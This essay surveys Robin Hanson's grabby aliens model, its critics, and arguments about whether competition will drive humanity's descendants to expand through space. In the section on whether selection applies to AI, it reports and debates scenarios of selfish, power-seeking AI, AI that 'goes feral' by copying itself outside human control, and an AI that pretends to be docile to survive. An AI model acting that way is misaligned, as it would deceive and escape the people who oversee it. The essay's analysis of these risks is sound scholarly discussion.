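# Robin Hanson on whether humanity's descendants will and should become grabby

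## What grabby civilizations are and what the model says about humanity's chances

A grabby civilization is one that expands fast through space, keeps expanding, visibly changes the volume it controls and stops new civilizations from arising there. A civilization that fails any of these tests, because it dies, stays home or leaves no visible mark, counts as quiet, as humanity does now. The idea is part of a long debate about why astronomers see no sign of intelligent life beyond Earth, and it matters for how far humanity's descendants, biological or artificial, might spread.

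Robin Hanson is an economist at George Mason University who has written about why we see no aliens since the 1990s. In 2021 he and three co-authors published a statistical model of where and when grabby civilizations appear.

Hanson makes two claims about our future. He predicts that some of our descendants will become grabby unless something stops them, because competition favours whoever expands. He also says we should want this. He deliberately keeps the prediction separate from the recommendation. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Robin Hanson* episode, he warned that mixing what is likely with what would be better leads to wishful thinking. In Minds Almost Meeting's *Aliens*, a conversation with the philosopher Agnes Callard, he said that lasting long enough to expand "might well be unlikely". The 2021 model is about aliens and proves neither claim. It bears on humanity's chances through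 one number that nobody knows.

### Why humans look early

The model starts from hard steps, the unlikely evolutionary transitions that must all happen before a planet produces a civilization like ours. Candidates include the origin of life, photosynthesis, complex cells and sexual reproduction. The physicist Brandon Carter worked out the statistics in 1983. If a planet stays habitable for a time T, and a step would take a much longer time a on average, the chance that the step happens within T is roughly T/a. The chance of completing n such steps in sequence is proportional to Tⁿ. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable twice as long has 64 times the chance of producing a civilization.

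Carter's statistics also give a way to estimate the number of hard steps. On the rare planets where all n steps succeed within the habitable window T, each step takes about T/(n+1) on average, however much the steps differ in difficulty, and the time left over at the end is about as long. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) apply this to Earth in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, using a habitable window of about 5.4 billion years. Complex life has about 1.1 billion years left here, which implies about 4 hard steps. Life first appeared about 0.4 billion years after the planet became habitable, which implies 12 or 13. They settle on six as a middle estimate and treat anything from three to twelve as plausible, though the evidence comes from only one planet. The mathematics is better supported. Doctors use the same model for cancer, where a cell typically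 needs six or seven rare mutations, and the data there confirm the power law.

About 95% of stars outlast the sun, some living two thousand times as long. If planets around those stars can host life, and if the chance of a civilization rises as the sixth power of the time available, then almost all civilizations in the universe should appear in the very distant future. Hanson and colleagues calculate that more than 99% of advanced life should arrive after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable longer than 50 billion years. Even if no planet stays habitable longer than 10 billion years, roughly the sun's lifetime, humanity is still in about the first tenth of arrivals if there are six hard steps.

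Many astronomers would answer that small, long-lived stars make bad hosts because their planets tend to keep one face turned to the star, suffer flares and lose their atmospheres early. The 2021 paper gives two replies. First, the puzzle remains unless small stars are nearly ruled out as hosts. Second, ruling them out assumes that advanced life must follow something like Earth's path, although ocean worlds are common and escape most of these problems.

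Hanson and his co-authors propose a deadline instead. The calculation above assumes that the birth of one civilization has no effect on later births. But if grabby civilizations will soon fill the universe, no civilization can arise later and see an empty sky. The trillions of later years then drop out of the comparison, and our date becomes ordinary among civilizations that arise before the deadline. The deadline changes only which civilizations we should compare ourselves with, not how fast life evolved on Earth.

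### Three parameters and what they imply

The model has three numbers to estimate. Grabby civilizations appear at random places, at a rate that rises as a power of time, and each expands at the same constant speed until it meets another.

Hanson and his coauthors estimate the birth power from the number of hard steps in Earth's history, and the birth constant, which sets how common grabby civilizations are overall, from today's date. They reason that if humans ever become grabby, it will happen within about ten million years, which is very short on this timescale, so they treat our date as a random draw from the dates at which grabby civilizations begin.

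We can estimate how fast grabby civilizations expand from the fact that we see none. If they expanded slowly, we would see them as huge discs in the sky, many far larger than the full moon. If they expand at close to the speed of light, their frontier arrives soon after its light does, so they have already taken most of the places from which they could be seen. An observer who still exists and sees none should therefore infer that they expand fast. Speeds below about a third of the speed of light fit the evidence badly, and the authors conclude that the true speed is over half the speed of light.

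With these inputs, Hanson and his colleagues estimate that grabby civilizations already hold 40–50% of the volume of the universe, that each will eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and that our descendants could meet one 200 million to 2 billion years from now. On their website, Grabby Aliens, they give the frequency as roughly one per million galaxies.

The model does not forecast that humanity will become grabby. It uses our date as a sample of grabby origins, but that date is informative even if we never expand. The paper compares this to someone standing on a strange planet who can tell from the way things bounce that a jump would carry them 1.3 metres, and so learns something about the planet's gravity without jumping. The paper even calls it "possible, and perhaps even desirable" that our descendants do not become grabby, which is quite different from what Hanson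 recommends under his own name.

### The ratio R

In the model, humanity's chance of becoming grabby depends on the ratio R, the number of civilizations at our level that stay quiet for each one that becomes grabby. The three observations do not determine R. If humanity is a typical quiet civilization, its chance of becoming grabby is about 1/R.

In *SETI Optimism is Human Future Pessimism*, Hanson (2021) starts from a figure of one grabby civilization per million galaxies and considers different values of R, the ratio of quiet to grabby civilizations. If R is 1,000, there are a thousand quiet civilizations per million galaxies, or one per thousand galaxies, and each has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming grabby. Hanson knows of no reason why humanity's chance would be different.

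This is why hope of finding aliens counts against hope for our own expansion. The data hold the number of grabby civilizations roughly fixed, so the only way to have more quiet neighbours is for more of them to fail to become grabby, and we are one of them. SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, needs a large R. Hanson and colleagues work out how large, for quiet civilizations that last a million years:

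| Where we expect to find one other quiet civilization | Value of R this requires | Humanity's chance, if typical |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere, active when the light now reaching us left it | over 1,000 | under 1 in 1,000 |
| In our galaxy, at any time up to now | over 10,000 | under 1 in 10,000 |
| In our galaxy, active now | over 10 million | under 1 in 10 million |

The thresholds are approximate. They apply to expansion at the speed of light, and at half that speed they fall by a factor of four or eight. Civilizations that last longer than a million years, or that leave beacons running after they die, would also be easier to find. Still, even with a tenfold error, the last row would be discouraging for anyone who hopes both to hear from a neighbour soon and to see humanity spread.

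People's intuitions about R are also inconsistent. In one of two Twitter polls Hanson ran in March 2021, the median estimate of the ratio of quiet to loud civilizations was about 2,500. In the other, which asked for the chance that humanity gives rise to a loud civilization within ten million years, the answers implied a ratio of about 2.5. The two questions are equivalent in the model, but the answers differ by a factor of a thousand.

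The table's figure of 10,000 is what R would have to reach if our galaxy had held another civilization. If it never did, 10,000 is a ceiling on R, and our chance of becoming grabby might be high. The astrophysicist Avi Loeb took the table to mean that this chance is below 1 in 10,000, and the astronomer David Kipping attributed a similar forecast to Hanson. Hanson (2024), in *Kipping on Grabby Aliens*, replies that he and his co-authors "give no estimate" of it. He is right about the logic, but the project's own website, Grabby Aliens, makes the mistake easy to make. It gives the ten-thousand figure and then adds, with an "alas", that our chance varies as the inverse of the ratio.

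A large R means that civilizations like ours rarely become grabby. How bad that is for us depends on the reason, which R does not show. Hanson and his co-authors think that in many of the futures where we do not expand, we are unable to, because we have gone extinct or become permanently limited. If most quiet civilizations simply prefer to stay quiet, a large R means we are unlikely to expand but is little evidence about whether we will survive.

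### Kipping's low odds and Cook's replication

Kipping disputes much more than that figure. In a 2024 video he objected that nobody knows whether the hard-steps model is true, that the earliness puzzle disappears if small red stars cannot host creatures like us, and that no experiment could falsify the existence of aliens who travel at close to the speed of light. He prefers a simpler picture in which intelligence may be close to inevitable on a planet like Earth, given a few billion years, but civilizations like ours almost never become grabby.

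Hanson's reply is strongest on the first point. If no step was hard and intelligence only had to wait for the sun to reach the right stage, it is a coincidence that the wait took about half of the sun's life, whereas hard steps make that timing expected. On speed, he notes that long before our descendants meet an alien, they will learn from engineering how fast anyone can travel. He concedes that finding ourselves at a star as large as the sun is modestly surprising. This supports Kipping's position, because our location would be normal if small stars did not count.

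Hanson's main objection is that Kipping gives no particular reason why the chance of moving from our stage to a visible one should be tiny. It must be tiny if intelligence is common among the roughly 10²⁴ stars in the observable universe and none of it is visible. Hanson finds this hard to reconcile with rough engineering studies in which interstellar travel looks feasible. He thinks it more likely that the bottleneck lies far in the past, in a rare kind of planet or an early accident that traps most life in a bad design. However, he has little engineering evidence for travel at the speeds the model implies. Loeb thinks near-light travel needs unrealistic energy and shielding. In response, Hanson cites promising designs for 15% of lightspeed, less than a third of the implied speed, and assumes that civilizations millions of years ahead of us could make up the difference.

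Tristan Cook made a different criticism by rebuilding the model and varying how one reasons from one's own existence. The self-sampling assumption treats you as a random pick from all the observers who actually exist in some chosen group, which favours theories in which we are typical, while the self-indication assumption treats you as a random pick from all possible observers, which favours theories with more observers like us. Cook found that grabby civilizations are almost certain to arise within our cosmic reach under the self-indication assumption. Under the self-sampling assumption, which in Cook's view the 2021 paper used without saying so, Cook found about 85% confidence that there will be none. That result depends heavily on whether long-lived stars can host advanced life; if they certainly can, grabby civilizations become likely again.

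Hanson (2022), in *Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument*, replies that Cook's starting assumptions determined the result. They favoured few hard steps and put the typical cap on planet lifetimes at around 10 billion years, whereas Hanson gives the actual median lifetime as 5,000 billion. A calculation that gives so little weight to many steps and long lifetimes cannot show that the two conflict. Hanson adds that the paper always allowed for few steps or short lifetimes as other ways to explain our early date. Cook reports the same conclusions from much flatter assumptions, which somewhat weakens Hanson's reply. Both sides are left with three possible explanations (few hard steps, short-lived habitable planets, or a deadline), and nobody yet has the evidence to choose among them.

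Self-indication, the rule that most favours the existence of grabby civilizations, also makes humanity less likely to become one. It makes grabby aliens nearly certain, but it also favours a large R, because more quiet civilizations mean more observers like us. Hanson and colleagues acknowledge this in passing. In the best-fitting world that Cook simulated, only about 2.5% of civilizations at our level become grabby, and Cook's assumptions excluded anything below 1%.

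### Expansion that nobody sees

All of this assumes that an expanding civilization will be visible. The philosopher Magnus Vinding has sketched an alternative in which "quiet expansionists" settle vast regions without visibly altering them, let new life evolve there, and intervene only when a young civilization threatens to become a rival. They might stay quiet to hold their society together, to hide from enemies, or to learn from the civilizations that emerge. A single defiant faction could reveal them, though Vinding argues that a much larger majority could keep it in check. He presents the idea as a conjecture. If it is true, we could already be inside such a region, and whoever controls it would ultimately decide whether our descendants expand.

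Ivliev reaches a similar picture from engineering in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (June 2026). Ivliev argues that expansion no longer needs settlers once AI systems can run and extend an industry beyond the home planet. A 10-kilogram probe at 1% of lightspeed carries about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, a trivial amount for such a civilization, and probes at that speed could cross the galaxy's disc in some ten million years. Sending them makes sense whenever the chance of a catastrophe at home, multiplied by the value of what would be lost, exceeds the cost of the probes. A cautious civilization would keep the probes small, mostly dormant and limited in how far they can copy themselves, so none of this would be visible from another galaxy. Ivliev therefore thinks the lack of a visible frontier is much weaker evidence than the grabby model assumes.

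How much this weakens the model depends on what we could observe. Hanson and colleagues considered the case in which grabby volumes look only subtly different from the rest of space. They could then no longer estimate the expansion speed, and astronomers might look for faint circular borders in the sky, but the rest of the model would hold as long as we could tell that we were not inside such a volume. In Vinding's scenario, we could not tell. That scenario also makes our early date harder to explain, because expansionists who let new life arise impose no deadline on it unless they change their policy later. Ivliev's scenario weakens the model less, since he too infers from the apparent absence of alien probes nearby that no old civilization of this kind arose within reach of us.

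Quiet expansion also makes R a weaker guide to our future. If our descendants spread through the galaxy in the way Ivliev describes, they would cause no visible change, so they would still count as quiet under the model's definitions. We could therefore have a low chance of becoming grabby but a good chance of reaching other stars.

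## Why competition might select for expansion

The 2021 model leaves humanity's chance of becoming grabby open. Hanson's reason for expecting expansion unless something prevents it comes from an older argument about competition. Hanson (1997), in *Evolved Preferences*, asked whether our descendants will want what we want, or whether evolutionary pressure will change the mix of values among them. The pressure he had in mind is selection, the process by which traits that leave more copies of themselves become a larger share of what exists, whether or not anyone wants this. Applied to space, the argument has five steps:

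1. Nobody chooses for humanity as a whole.
2. Its parts differ in what they want. Today these are people, firms and states; later they may be colonies and machines.
3. Once travel between stars is feasible, some of them will try to expand.
4. Those that succeed gain resources and leave more descendants than those that stay, and the descendants tend to share the inclination to expand.
5. So expansion happens unless someone stops every part that tries it.

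A majority that prefers to stay home can prevent expansion only by keeping everyone else from leaving for as long as leaving is possible. A single failure is enough to let expansion begin. Hanson treats world government as a main obstacle to expansion because it might be able to keep everyone from leaving.

Three conclusions about expansion are easy to confuse, but they need different amounts of support. The first is that someone will expand, which follows from variety and workable technology alone, without any selection. The second is that expanders will come to dominate, which also requires their descendants to inherit the inclination to expand and to keep what they take. Hanson writes in *The Great Filter* that colonists who travel too slowly, linger too long or choose not to replicate "become outnumbered by others". The third is that expanders will end up valuing only reproduction. This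 is a much stronger claim, because it requires many rounds of competition so close that anyone who devotes resources to other goals falls behind. A grabby future does not depend on this third claim, although much of the criticism is aimed at it.

### The race at the frontier

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, modelled a wave of colonists who send "seeds" to "oases" such as stars, build up resources there and launch seeds of their own. He assumes that colonists' values vary or can mutate, that colonies are free to act on them, and that alien civilizations are far enough away to leave room for a long race. He also assumes that technology has stopped improving and that nobody can enforce property rights over an empty oasis, so whoever lands first keeps it. Under these conditions, whoever is at the front after a long race will descend from those who moved fastest, whatever the first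 colonists wanted.

How fast a lineage moves depends on its stops as well as its flights. Let x be the distance of one hop, T the time from one landing to the next, and v the speed of a seed in flight. A colony then has T − x/v years to grow before it launches. If R is the resources it can build in that time, C the cost of a seed, and A the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the trip, the number of surviving offspring per colony is

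G = R(T − x/v) / (C × A)

The winning strategy makes x/T as large as possible while keeping G at 1 or above.

Suppose colonies grow for 100 years and then send seeds ten light-years at half the speed of light. The flight takes 20 years, so the lineage advances ten light-years every 120 years. If three seeds per colony survive, that is more than the lineage needs to keep advancing. A rival lineage could launch fewer seeds after 80 years and, as long as one survives, cover the same distance every 100 years. Competition of this kind removes the surplus until, at a stable frontier, only one seed per colony survives on average, however many the colony launches.

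The model also predicts how many resources colonists put into each seed. If one plain seed in a trillion survives a trip and the danger per light-year is constant, a seed twice as tough survives one time in a million. A colony would therefore put up to a million times as many resources into the tougher seed. Under the same constant danger, frontier colonies wait to launch until their local growth rate begins to fall. If our own descendants followed such strategies from the start, they would not leave the solar system in earnest until economic growth, which has long been accelerating, began to slow.

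Colonists who fall behind through bad luck still have their ancestors' preferences, so they hurry after the frontier instead of settling down. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. He suggested in 1998 that such a wave might already have passed our sun, because the region behind it would be quiet and full of unused resources.

That picture fits badly with the later idea of a grabby civilization, which requires some colonists to stay. Pure selection for speed would leave behind a nearly empty region where new life could arise. The 1998 paper also acknowledges that slower waves with different preferences might follow the first and use what it ignored, but leaves them largely unexamined. A second wave at 79% of the first one's speed would cover about half the volume the first one did.

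### Who stays behind

Hanson (2008), in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, retold the story in words as a forecast for a million years from now. He gave at least a 5 percent chance that his assumptions would apply well to at least 5 percent of our descendants. That estimate covers all the assumptions together, including survival, no aliens nearby, technology at its limits and weak coordination among colonists, so it is not his estimate of the chance that humanity expands at all.

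In the chapter, Hanson argues that competition would become hard to reverse once enough colonists, with enough variety, have got far enough away. At that point, he writes, "the competition genie would be out of the bottle". While the economy around Earth is growing quickly, later and richer pursuers can overrun a breakaway colony, but they lose that advantage as growth and innovation slow. Colonists moving away near the speed of light are also hard to threaten or reward from behind.

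Life at the frontier is then "hardscrapple", meaning tough and without luxuries. Colonies grow as fast as they can and ignore what happens to the oasis after their seeds have gone. But Hanson now allows that a lineage can divert a tiny fraction of its resources, at oases far behind the front, to settlers who stay and stop expanding, and still remain competitive for a long time. Even a few such settlers would eventually fill the region. He assumes that defending a developed oasis takes far fewer resources than invading one across interstellar space, so the settlers would also keep it.

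In Hanson's words, competition for the frontier selects "only weakly" against leaving settlers behind, so what happens in most of settled space could depend on fairly arbitrary habits that frontier colonists brought with them. The race could therefore determine whose descendants own the stars but have much less influence on what they do there. This supports the claim that expanders dominate but weakens the claim that they care only about expansion.

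Hanson says the evolutionary analysis applies only if personalities are stable enough from one generation to the next, there are enough generations, and colonists vary enough. He thinks enough generations could make up for limited initial variety if a few lineages put winning the race above everything else.

The number of generations depends on how far a seed can travel. Hanson assumes that no seed can reliably and rapidly cross a million light-years in one voyage. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, contrasts his short hops with long-range settlement, which takes few generations. Crossing 10 billion light-years takes a billion generations in ten-light-year hops, but 10,000 in million-light-year hops. If probes were sent directly from home to distant galaxies, selection would have almost no generations in which to act.

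### Descendants who know they want descendants

Hanson later made the strongest version of the claim about values in *On Evolved Values* (2021). He starts from the premise that evolution favours creatures that act as if they wanted many descendants. Humans do this clumsily, through many habits and desires that we poorly understand. He predicts that with enough further evolution our descendants will "directly and abstractly know that they simply value more descendants". He reasons that a simple, explicit goal works better in varied and changing environments than urges suited to one environment.

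Hanson applies this argument to both biological and artificial descendants, and to almost any society that leaves room for selection. If mobs punish people who break their norms, selection favours pleasing the mob. If a government decides who may reproduce, selection favours gaining influence over the government. Selection also operates if whole communities reproduce as units. A person can decline to compete, but tendencies like theirs will then make up a shrinking share of future behaviour. The only way he sees to avoid this is to stop evolution or slow it nearly to a halt.

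He also answers people who expect to win through cultural influence. Someone might make the colour purple more popular, but the colour's popularity will fade once the people and habits that promoted it decline, unless purple helps the rest of their way of life to reproduce.

The argument is weakest where it moves from behaviour to values, because selection acts on what creatures do, and different values can lead to the same actions. Hanson added that there may be stable arrangements in which maximizing reproduction also serves other values, though he expected them to be hard to maintain. In a later post, *More On Evolved Values*, he partly changed his mind. He compares the conscious mind to a press secretary, whose job is to make a good impression. The values it professes help to attract allies and show loyalty to a group, so evolved descendants may sincerely hold various things sacred, much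 as we do. This makes them less alien than he had thought. But he still thinks it makes sense for some part of such a mind, beneath the values it professes, to want long-term evolutionary influence.

### Shulman's patient colonists

If expansion is useful for almost any goal, people with humane goals can expand too. In *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading* (2012), the researcher Carl Shulman imagines two neighbouring civilizations that start to expand at about the same time. The Locusts care only about spreading quickly, while the Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with rich and happy lives. Shulman argues that the Eudaimonians can spread almost as fast by copying the Locusts' strategy until they reach the most distant accessible galaxies, and only then using resources for welfare.

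The extra cost is an instruction. A self-replicating probe already needs fuel, propulsion, manufacturing equipment and a huge store of data, perhaps many exabytes. An order to create good lives later, or to obey further orders that follow behind the frontier, might add one part in a billion to the data. Data makes up little of the probe's mass, so the order might slow expansion by only one part in a trillion. Over 10 billion light-years, that penalty comes to

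10,000,000,000 × 0.000000000001 = 0.01 light-years

or less than four days at the speed of light. Random differences in the spacing of stars would matter far more.

A 1 percent penalty, however, would leave the Eudaimonians 100 million light-years behind over the same distance, about a thousand times the width of our galaxy. Even if the Eudaimonians started ten light-years ahead in some direction, the Locusts would catch up within the first thousand light-years. Shulman's argument therefore works for values that colonists can postpone, but less well for values that restrict how they travel. A civilization that refused to strip certain systems for fuel, or stopped to make sure its machines were not suffering, could easily lose 1 percent.

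The argument also requires the race to end. In endless space, a civilization that was slower by even a trillionth would be a trillion light-years behind after a trillion trillion light-years, and the faster one would have enclosed it. But cosmic expansion carries distant galaxies away from us, and Shulman notes that only those within a few billion light-years are potentially reachable. As the last of these fill up, the Eudaimonians have less and less reason to devote resources to speed and can start using them for what they originally wanted.

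Finally, the instruction has to survive copying. If some probes lost it, their descendants would go on racing and using up resources. Biological reproduction makes many errors, but computers can compare redundant copies and use error-correcting codes, so Shulman expects serious mutations to be many orders of magnitude rarer. This removes much of the variation that Hanson's frontier model depends on.

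Hanson replied in the comments and accepted much of this. He wrote that a group that controls a large share of the initial frontier can control a large share of the unburned resources at the end, if it first competes as aggressively as everyone else. He added that this takes "a lot of foresight and self-control". Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a patient human. That is a good answer if the designers can reliably settle the probe's goals before launch, but Hanson's doubt remains if they cannot or if they launch in a hurry because rivals are leaving.

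Hanson also pointed Shulman to his own work on staying behind, where he had already concluded, similarly, that selection only weakly opposes other uses of resources. The two differ mainly over how likely anyone is to plan so far ahead. Neither gives a reason to think humane colonists would stay at home. Shulman's objection weakens the claim that only reproduction will matter, but if anything it strengthens the case for expansion, because it implies that more kinds of people would have a motive to go.

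### Selection within and between civilizations

Jim Buhler, who writes about the values that might control the long-term future, describes two levels at which selection could act. Within a civilization, the people or machines whose values best suit survival and expansion gain a larger share of its resources. Between civilizations, those with more expansionist values take more territory. Buhler thinks selection within a civilization matters far more because it has many more opportunities to act, unless the civilization fixes its values early, which would leave only competition with other civilizations.

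The grabby aliens model gives all expanding civilizations the same speed, so it reveals little about competition between those with different values. The only difference it includes is between civilizations that expand and those that stay quiet.

Buhler uses two groups to illustrate selection within a civilization. "Pure grabbers" want expansion for its own sake, while "safe grabbers" accept it only if it meets some safety standard. If the groups race separately, the pure grabbers tend to win. If the safe grabbers join the other group's project to make it more careful, they slow it down, and those who insist on caution are gradually pushed out. Buhler is uncertain how strong this effect is, partly because of Shulman's argument.

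One reader replied that both effects are probably weak, because the people now competing to control advanced AI seem somewhat, but not drastically, more grabby than average, and because strong selection needs many different agents competing over a long period. Buhler agreed that there would be little selection within a civilization if an early AI system fixed its values permanently. But he could imagine AI systems remaining under the control of people with different aims, so that competition among those aims continues. He added that the relevant race has not begun, since nobody is settling space yet.

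If values are fixed early, we can no longer expect selection to produce expansion regardless of what the first powerful decision-makers want. Our descendants would still expand, without any further selection, if the fixed values favour it. But nobody would leave if those values oppose expansion and whoever holds them can enforce them everywhere.

### Does selection apply to AI?

Hanson wrote in 2023 that future human-level AIs are "literally our descendants", a claim that *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024) quotes and disputes. Whether or not that label is right, the selection argument requires AI systems to vary, to pass on their traits and to differ in how many copies they leave.

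The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks has argued that AIs will meet the biologist Richard Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, and that competition between companies and states will therefore produce selfish, power-seeking AI. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich (2024) accept that AI development can meet these conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding also meets them, but breeders have often killed aggressive dogs or kept them from reproducing, producing many gentle and obedient breeds.

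Boudry and Friederich argue that AI is still domesticated because people control its reproduction. They decide which systems to build, copy and release, so selection favours whatever those people want. Developers also borrow ideas across competing product lines and redesign systems in large leaps, whereas biological evolution mostly proceeds through small inherited changes.

Market pressure could push selectors towards dangerous products, but Boudry and Friederich point out that commercial aviation became safer under intense competition because passengers and regulators demanded it. They concede that AI is harder to regulate because its uses are varied and its inner workings opaque. "Domesticated" systems can also be dangerous, since an army could breed lethal ones, as some people breed fighting dogs.

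They agree with Hendrycks that selection could well make AI systems selfish and dangerous if the systems "go feral", copying themselves without human supervision and competing for resources over many generations. In a 2026 paper on AI systems that can themselves evolve, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels make a similar distinction between "breeder" scenarios, where humans control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in open environments. Boudry replies in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that uncontrolled AI evolution would be dangerous but is further off than they suggest. Their *Reply to Boudry* (2026) answers that a threat this serious calls for precaution even without scientific certainty.

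Boudry and Friederich's dispute with Hendrycks is about AI on Earth, where people can still decide which systems get copied. Their case against him does not directly apply to interstellar colonists, because nobody can make that decision on the frontier Hanson describes. By their own test, a self-replicating probe a thousand light-years away is feral, since no human controls its reproduction.

Boudry and Friederich note that intelligent AI systems free of human control might plan their own evolution instead of leaving it to blind selection. Hanson could answer that planning does not end competition, because if lineages with different plans want the same stars, the plans that produce more colonies will become more common. This answer works only if the plans differ. If people shape the values of the first probes while they still control them, and the probes copy those values as faithfully as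 Shulman expects, selection may have little variation to act on.

The comparison with dogs also raises a problem for *On Evolved Values*. Spaniels have descendants because they are gentle, but they do not value having descendants. Hanson expects more abstract minds to work out what their habits are for and adopt that as their goal. Boudry and Friederich would ask where the new goal comes from. They argue that an AI system that only pretends to be docile in order to survive must already care about its own survival, so the pretence cannot explain how it came to care. Over enough generations, selection could supply the missing motive, but only if traces of it appear and nobody removes them.

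## What could keep humanity from expanding

Hanson worries mainly about two things that could stop every group that tries to leave. A world government, meaning any authority that can enforce common rules on a whole civilization, might forbid leaving, or our civilization might decay before anyone gets far.

### Why a world government would ban colonies

In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, Hanson begins with how governance has grown. Forager bands enforced norms on their members for at least a million years, farming societies enforced them on larger populations, and states today use local laws to enforce norms that much of the world shares. Organizations have also kept growing, so he thinks much stronger global governance is likely within the coming centuries. He says few people want to govern on a smaller scale, even where governments fail. He cites the war on drugs, which keeps receiving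 more money and power although it seems unwinnable.

He expects such a government to manage economic competition, overpopulation and changes in values that would leave our descendants caring about very different things than we do. Artificial life, which he thinks will begin to dominate in a few centuries, would make these problems worse because selection could change it much faster than it changes us.

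Independent colonies would threaten these solutions. A colony that set its own rules could let its population explode and its values drift, or outcompete industries at home. Its independence would also lower the status of whoever runs the central government.

Distance makes colonies hard to control. A colony 25 light-years away waits 50 years for the answer to any question, so it cannot seek approval for its decisions. Nor can its people take part in government as equals without delaying decisions for everyone. One of Hanson's readers asked why a governor and garrison that far away would keep obeying orders. If they rebelled, the news would take 25 years to reach home, and a fleet travelling at half the speed of light would need another 50 years to arrive.

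One lasting failure to enforce regulations would undo every success elsewhere, and the risk of such a failure rises with the number of colonies, the distance between them and the power of their technology. Hanson concludes that rulers who value their regulations would be tempted to ban interstellar settlement beyond what they can manage.

A ban is easier to enforce than distant rule because everyone it applies to is still nearby, but it has to work for a very long time. Another reader pointed out that people escape even from North Korea, and asked what kind of tyranny could reduce that number to zero forever. For a ban to have even odds of lasting a million years, a constant risk of failure could be no higher than about one in 1.4 million per year. Hanson expects rebels to keep looking for a way out but does not predict who would win.

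A ban would also put a civilization at a "great disadvantage" if it ever met a grabby one. Hanson thinks this would deter nobody, because the meeting might be a billion years away and rulers could tell themselves that no grabby aliens exist.

States have given up expansion before. Ming China built some of the largest fleets the world had seen, sent them as far as East Africa and then stopped. But the Ming did not rule Europe, whose competing states went on to cross the oceans. The obstacle Hanson describes would keep humanity from expanding only if a single authority ruled everyone.

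Hanson's example of a civilization that stopped itself from expanding is speculative. He reasons that if aliens are behind some UFOs, they are probably millions of years ahead of us and yet have not filled the universe, so a strong and lasting government must have prevented it. He suggests they may have come here to impose the same rule on us. Unless these aliens exist, the example is no evidence that such a ban is possible.

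### When competition would not decide

Guive Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, asks more generally what could stop competition from settling our future. Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. The rise of farming is the main historical example. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than foragers, but farmland supported more people, so farmers tended to win fights over land. Any of three conditions could in principle prevent something similar:

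- a world government that bans practices which bring a competitive advantage;
- coordination among separate powers that is strong enough to do the same;
- a defensive advantage so large that local authorities can ignore their competitors.

Assadi finds it hard to see how humanity could avoid an evolutionary future without at least one of these three conditions. If that is right, the chance that all three fail is a lower bound on the chance of such a future. If someone gives the conditions chances of 50%, 40% and 30%, each assuming the earlier ones have failed, the lower bound is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7, or 21%. These numbers are only an illustration, and Assadi does not argue for any particular estimate.

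The three conditions are not equally important for space expansion. A defensive advantage protects people who stay at home, but it stops nobody from leaving, and it would help colonists keep what they take. Coordination would prevent expansion only if it included everyone who could launch a ship. Assadi describes how the fishers of Alanya in Turkey prevented overfishing in the 1970s by limiting licences, drawing lots for fishing spots and moving to the next spot each day. They enforced these rules themselves, but a fisher in the wrong spot is easy to notice and can go to the right one the next day. A small probe on its way to another star might escape notice, and nobody could call it back.

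A world government could do more to prevent expansion, and competition would no longer determine whether humanity became grabby. But the government might still choose to expand.

Assadi also explains how a government might last much longer than any has so far, using artificial general intelligence (AGI) to make decisions and enforce laws. Assadi defines AGI as AI that can do almost all human work better or more cheaply than people. Such a system would not have to age or die, and it could protect its values from copying errors, as Shulman's probes would. Its operators could also reset it if its goals began to change.

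This weakens Hanson's argument from distance. If a government could send a faithful copy of its law-enforcing AI with every ship, it would not have to wait 50 years to give an order. It could allow settlement on its own terms, so it would have less reason to ban it. But the copies would have to stay loyal for as long as the colonies last, and a single corrupted copy could be the failure Hanson describes. Assadi adds in a note that even a civilization that has solved these problems at home will face them again whenever it meets another.

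### Is a world government likely?

The long trend is towards larger units, from single cells to animal societies and from small bands to superpowers. But as Assadi says, no state has ever ruled the world. A world state could emerge by agreement, or by conquest if one country's economy suddenly began to grow faster than the rest. The industrial revolution took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%, and a similar jump could take a country that now has 15% to about 95%.

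Recent history is less encouraging for anyone who wants a world government. One reader told Hanson that the UN, the World Trade Organization, NATO and the EU are getting weaker, partly because technology has removed much of the need for them. Assadi notes that global bodies generally lack the power to use force. The International Atomic Energy Agency can withhold help with civilian nuclear power from a country it thinks is building a bomb, but it cannot make the country stop.

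In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson accepts that today's forms of government seem to get less competent as they grow, and he thinks a world government built on them probably wouldn't last long. He worries that someone will invent a better form, and he has proposed one himself. Under futarchy, people choose measurable goals and use betting markets to decide which policies are most likely to achieve them. If futarchy works as well as he hopes, it could make a very large government competent, and the future would then depend on that government's goals.

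A world futarchy that aimed to preserve itself and please its residents might be very good at preventing rivals from arising, while the population shrank "comfortably toward extinction". One reader thought a world futarchy would almost certainly choose such goals, since the aims that global institutions already agree on tend toward stability and comfort.

The weakness of present institutions is good evidence against a ban on expansion in the next few decades, but much weaker evidence against one in the next few centuries, the period Hanson has in mind.

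### The long reflection

Some philosophers want humanity, once it is safe, to go through a "long reflection", a period for working out what is valuable before taking irreversible steps such as settling other stars. The EA Forum's *Long reflection* entry collects several suggested lengths. Toby Ord, who set out the idea in his 2020 book *The Precipice*, says centuries or more. Hilary Greaves and colleagues at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute suggest perhaps tens of thousands of years, Wei Dai thousands or millions, and William MacAskill perhaps a million. The institute's research agenda, quoted in MichaelA's *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020), gives "whether to attempt spreading to the stars" as an example of a decision that might have to wait.

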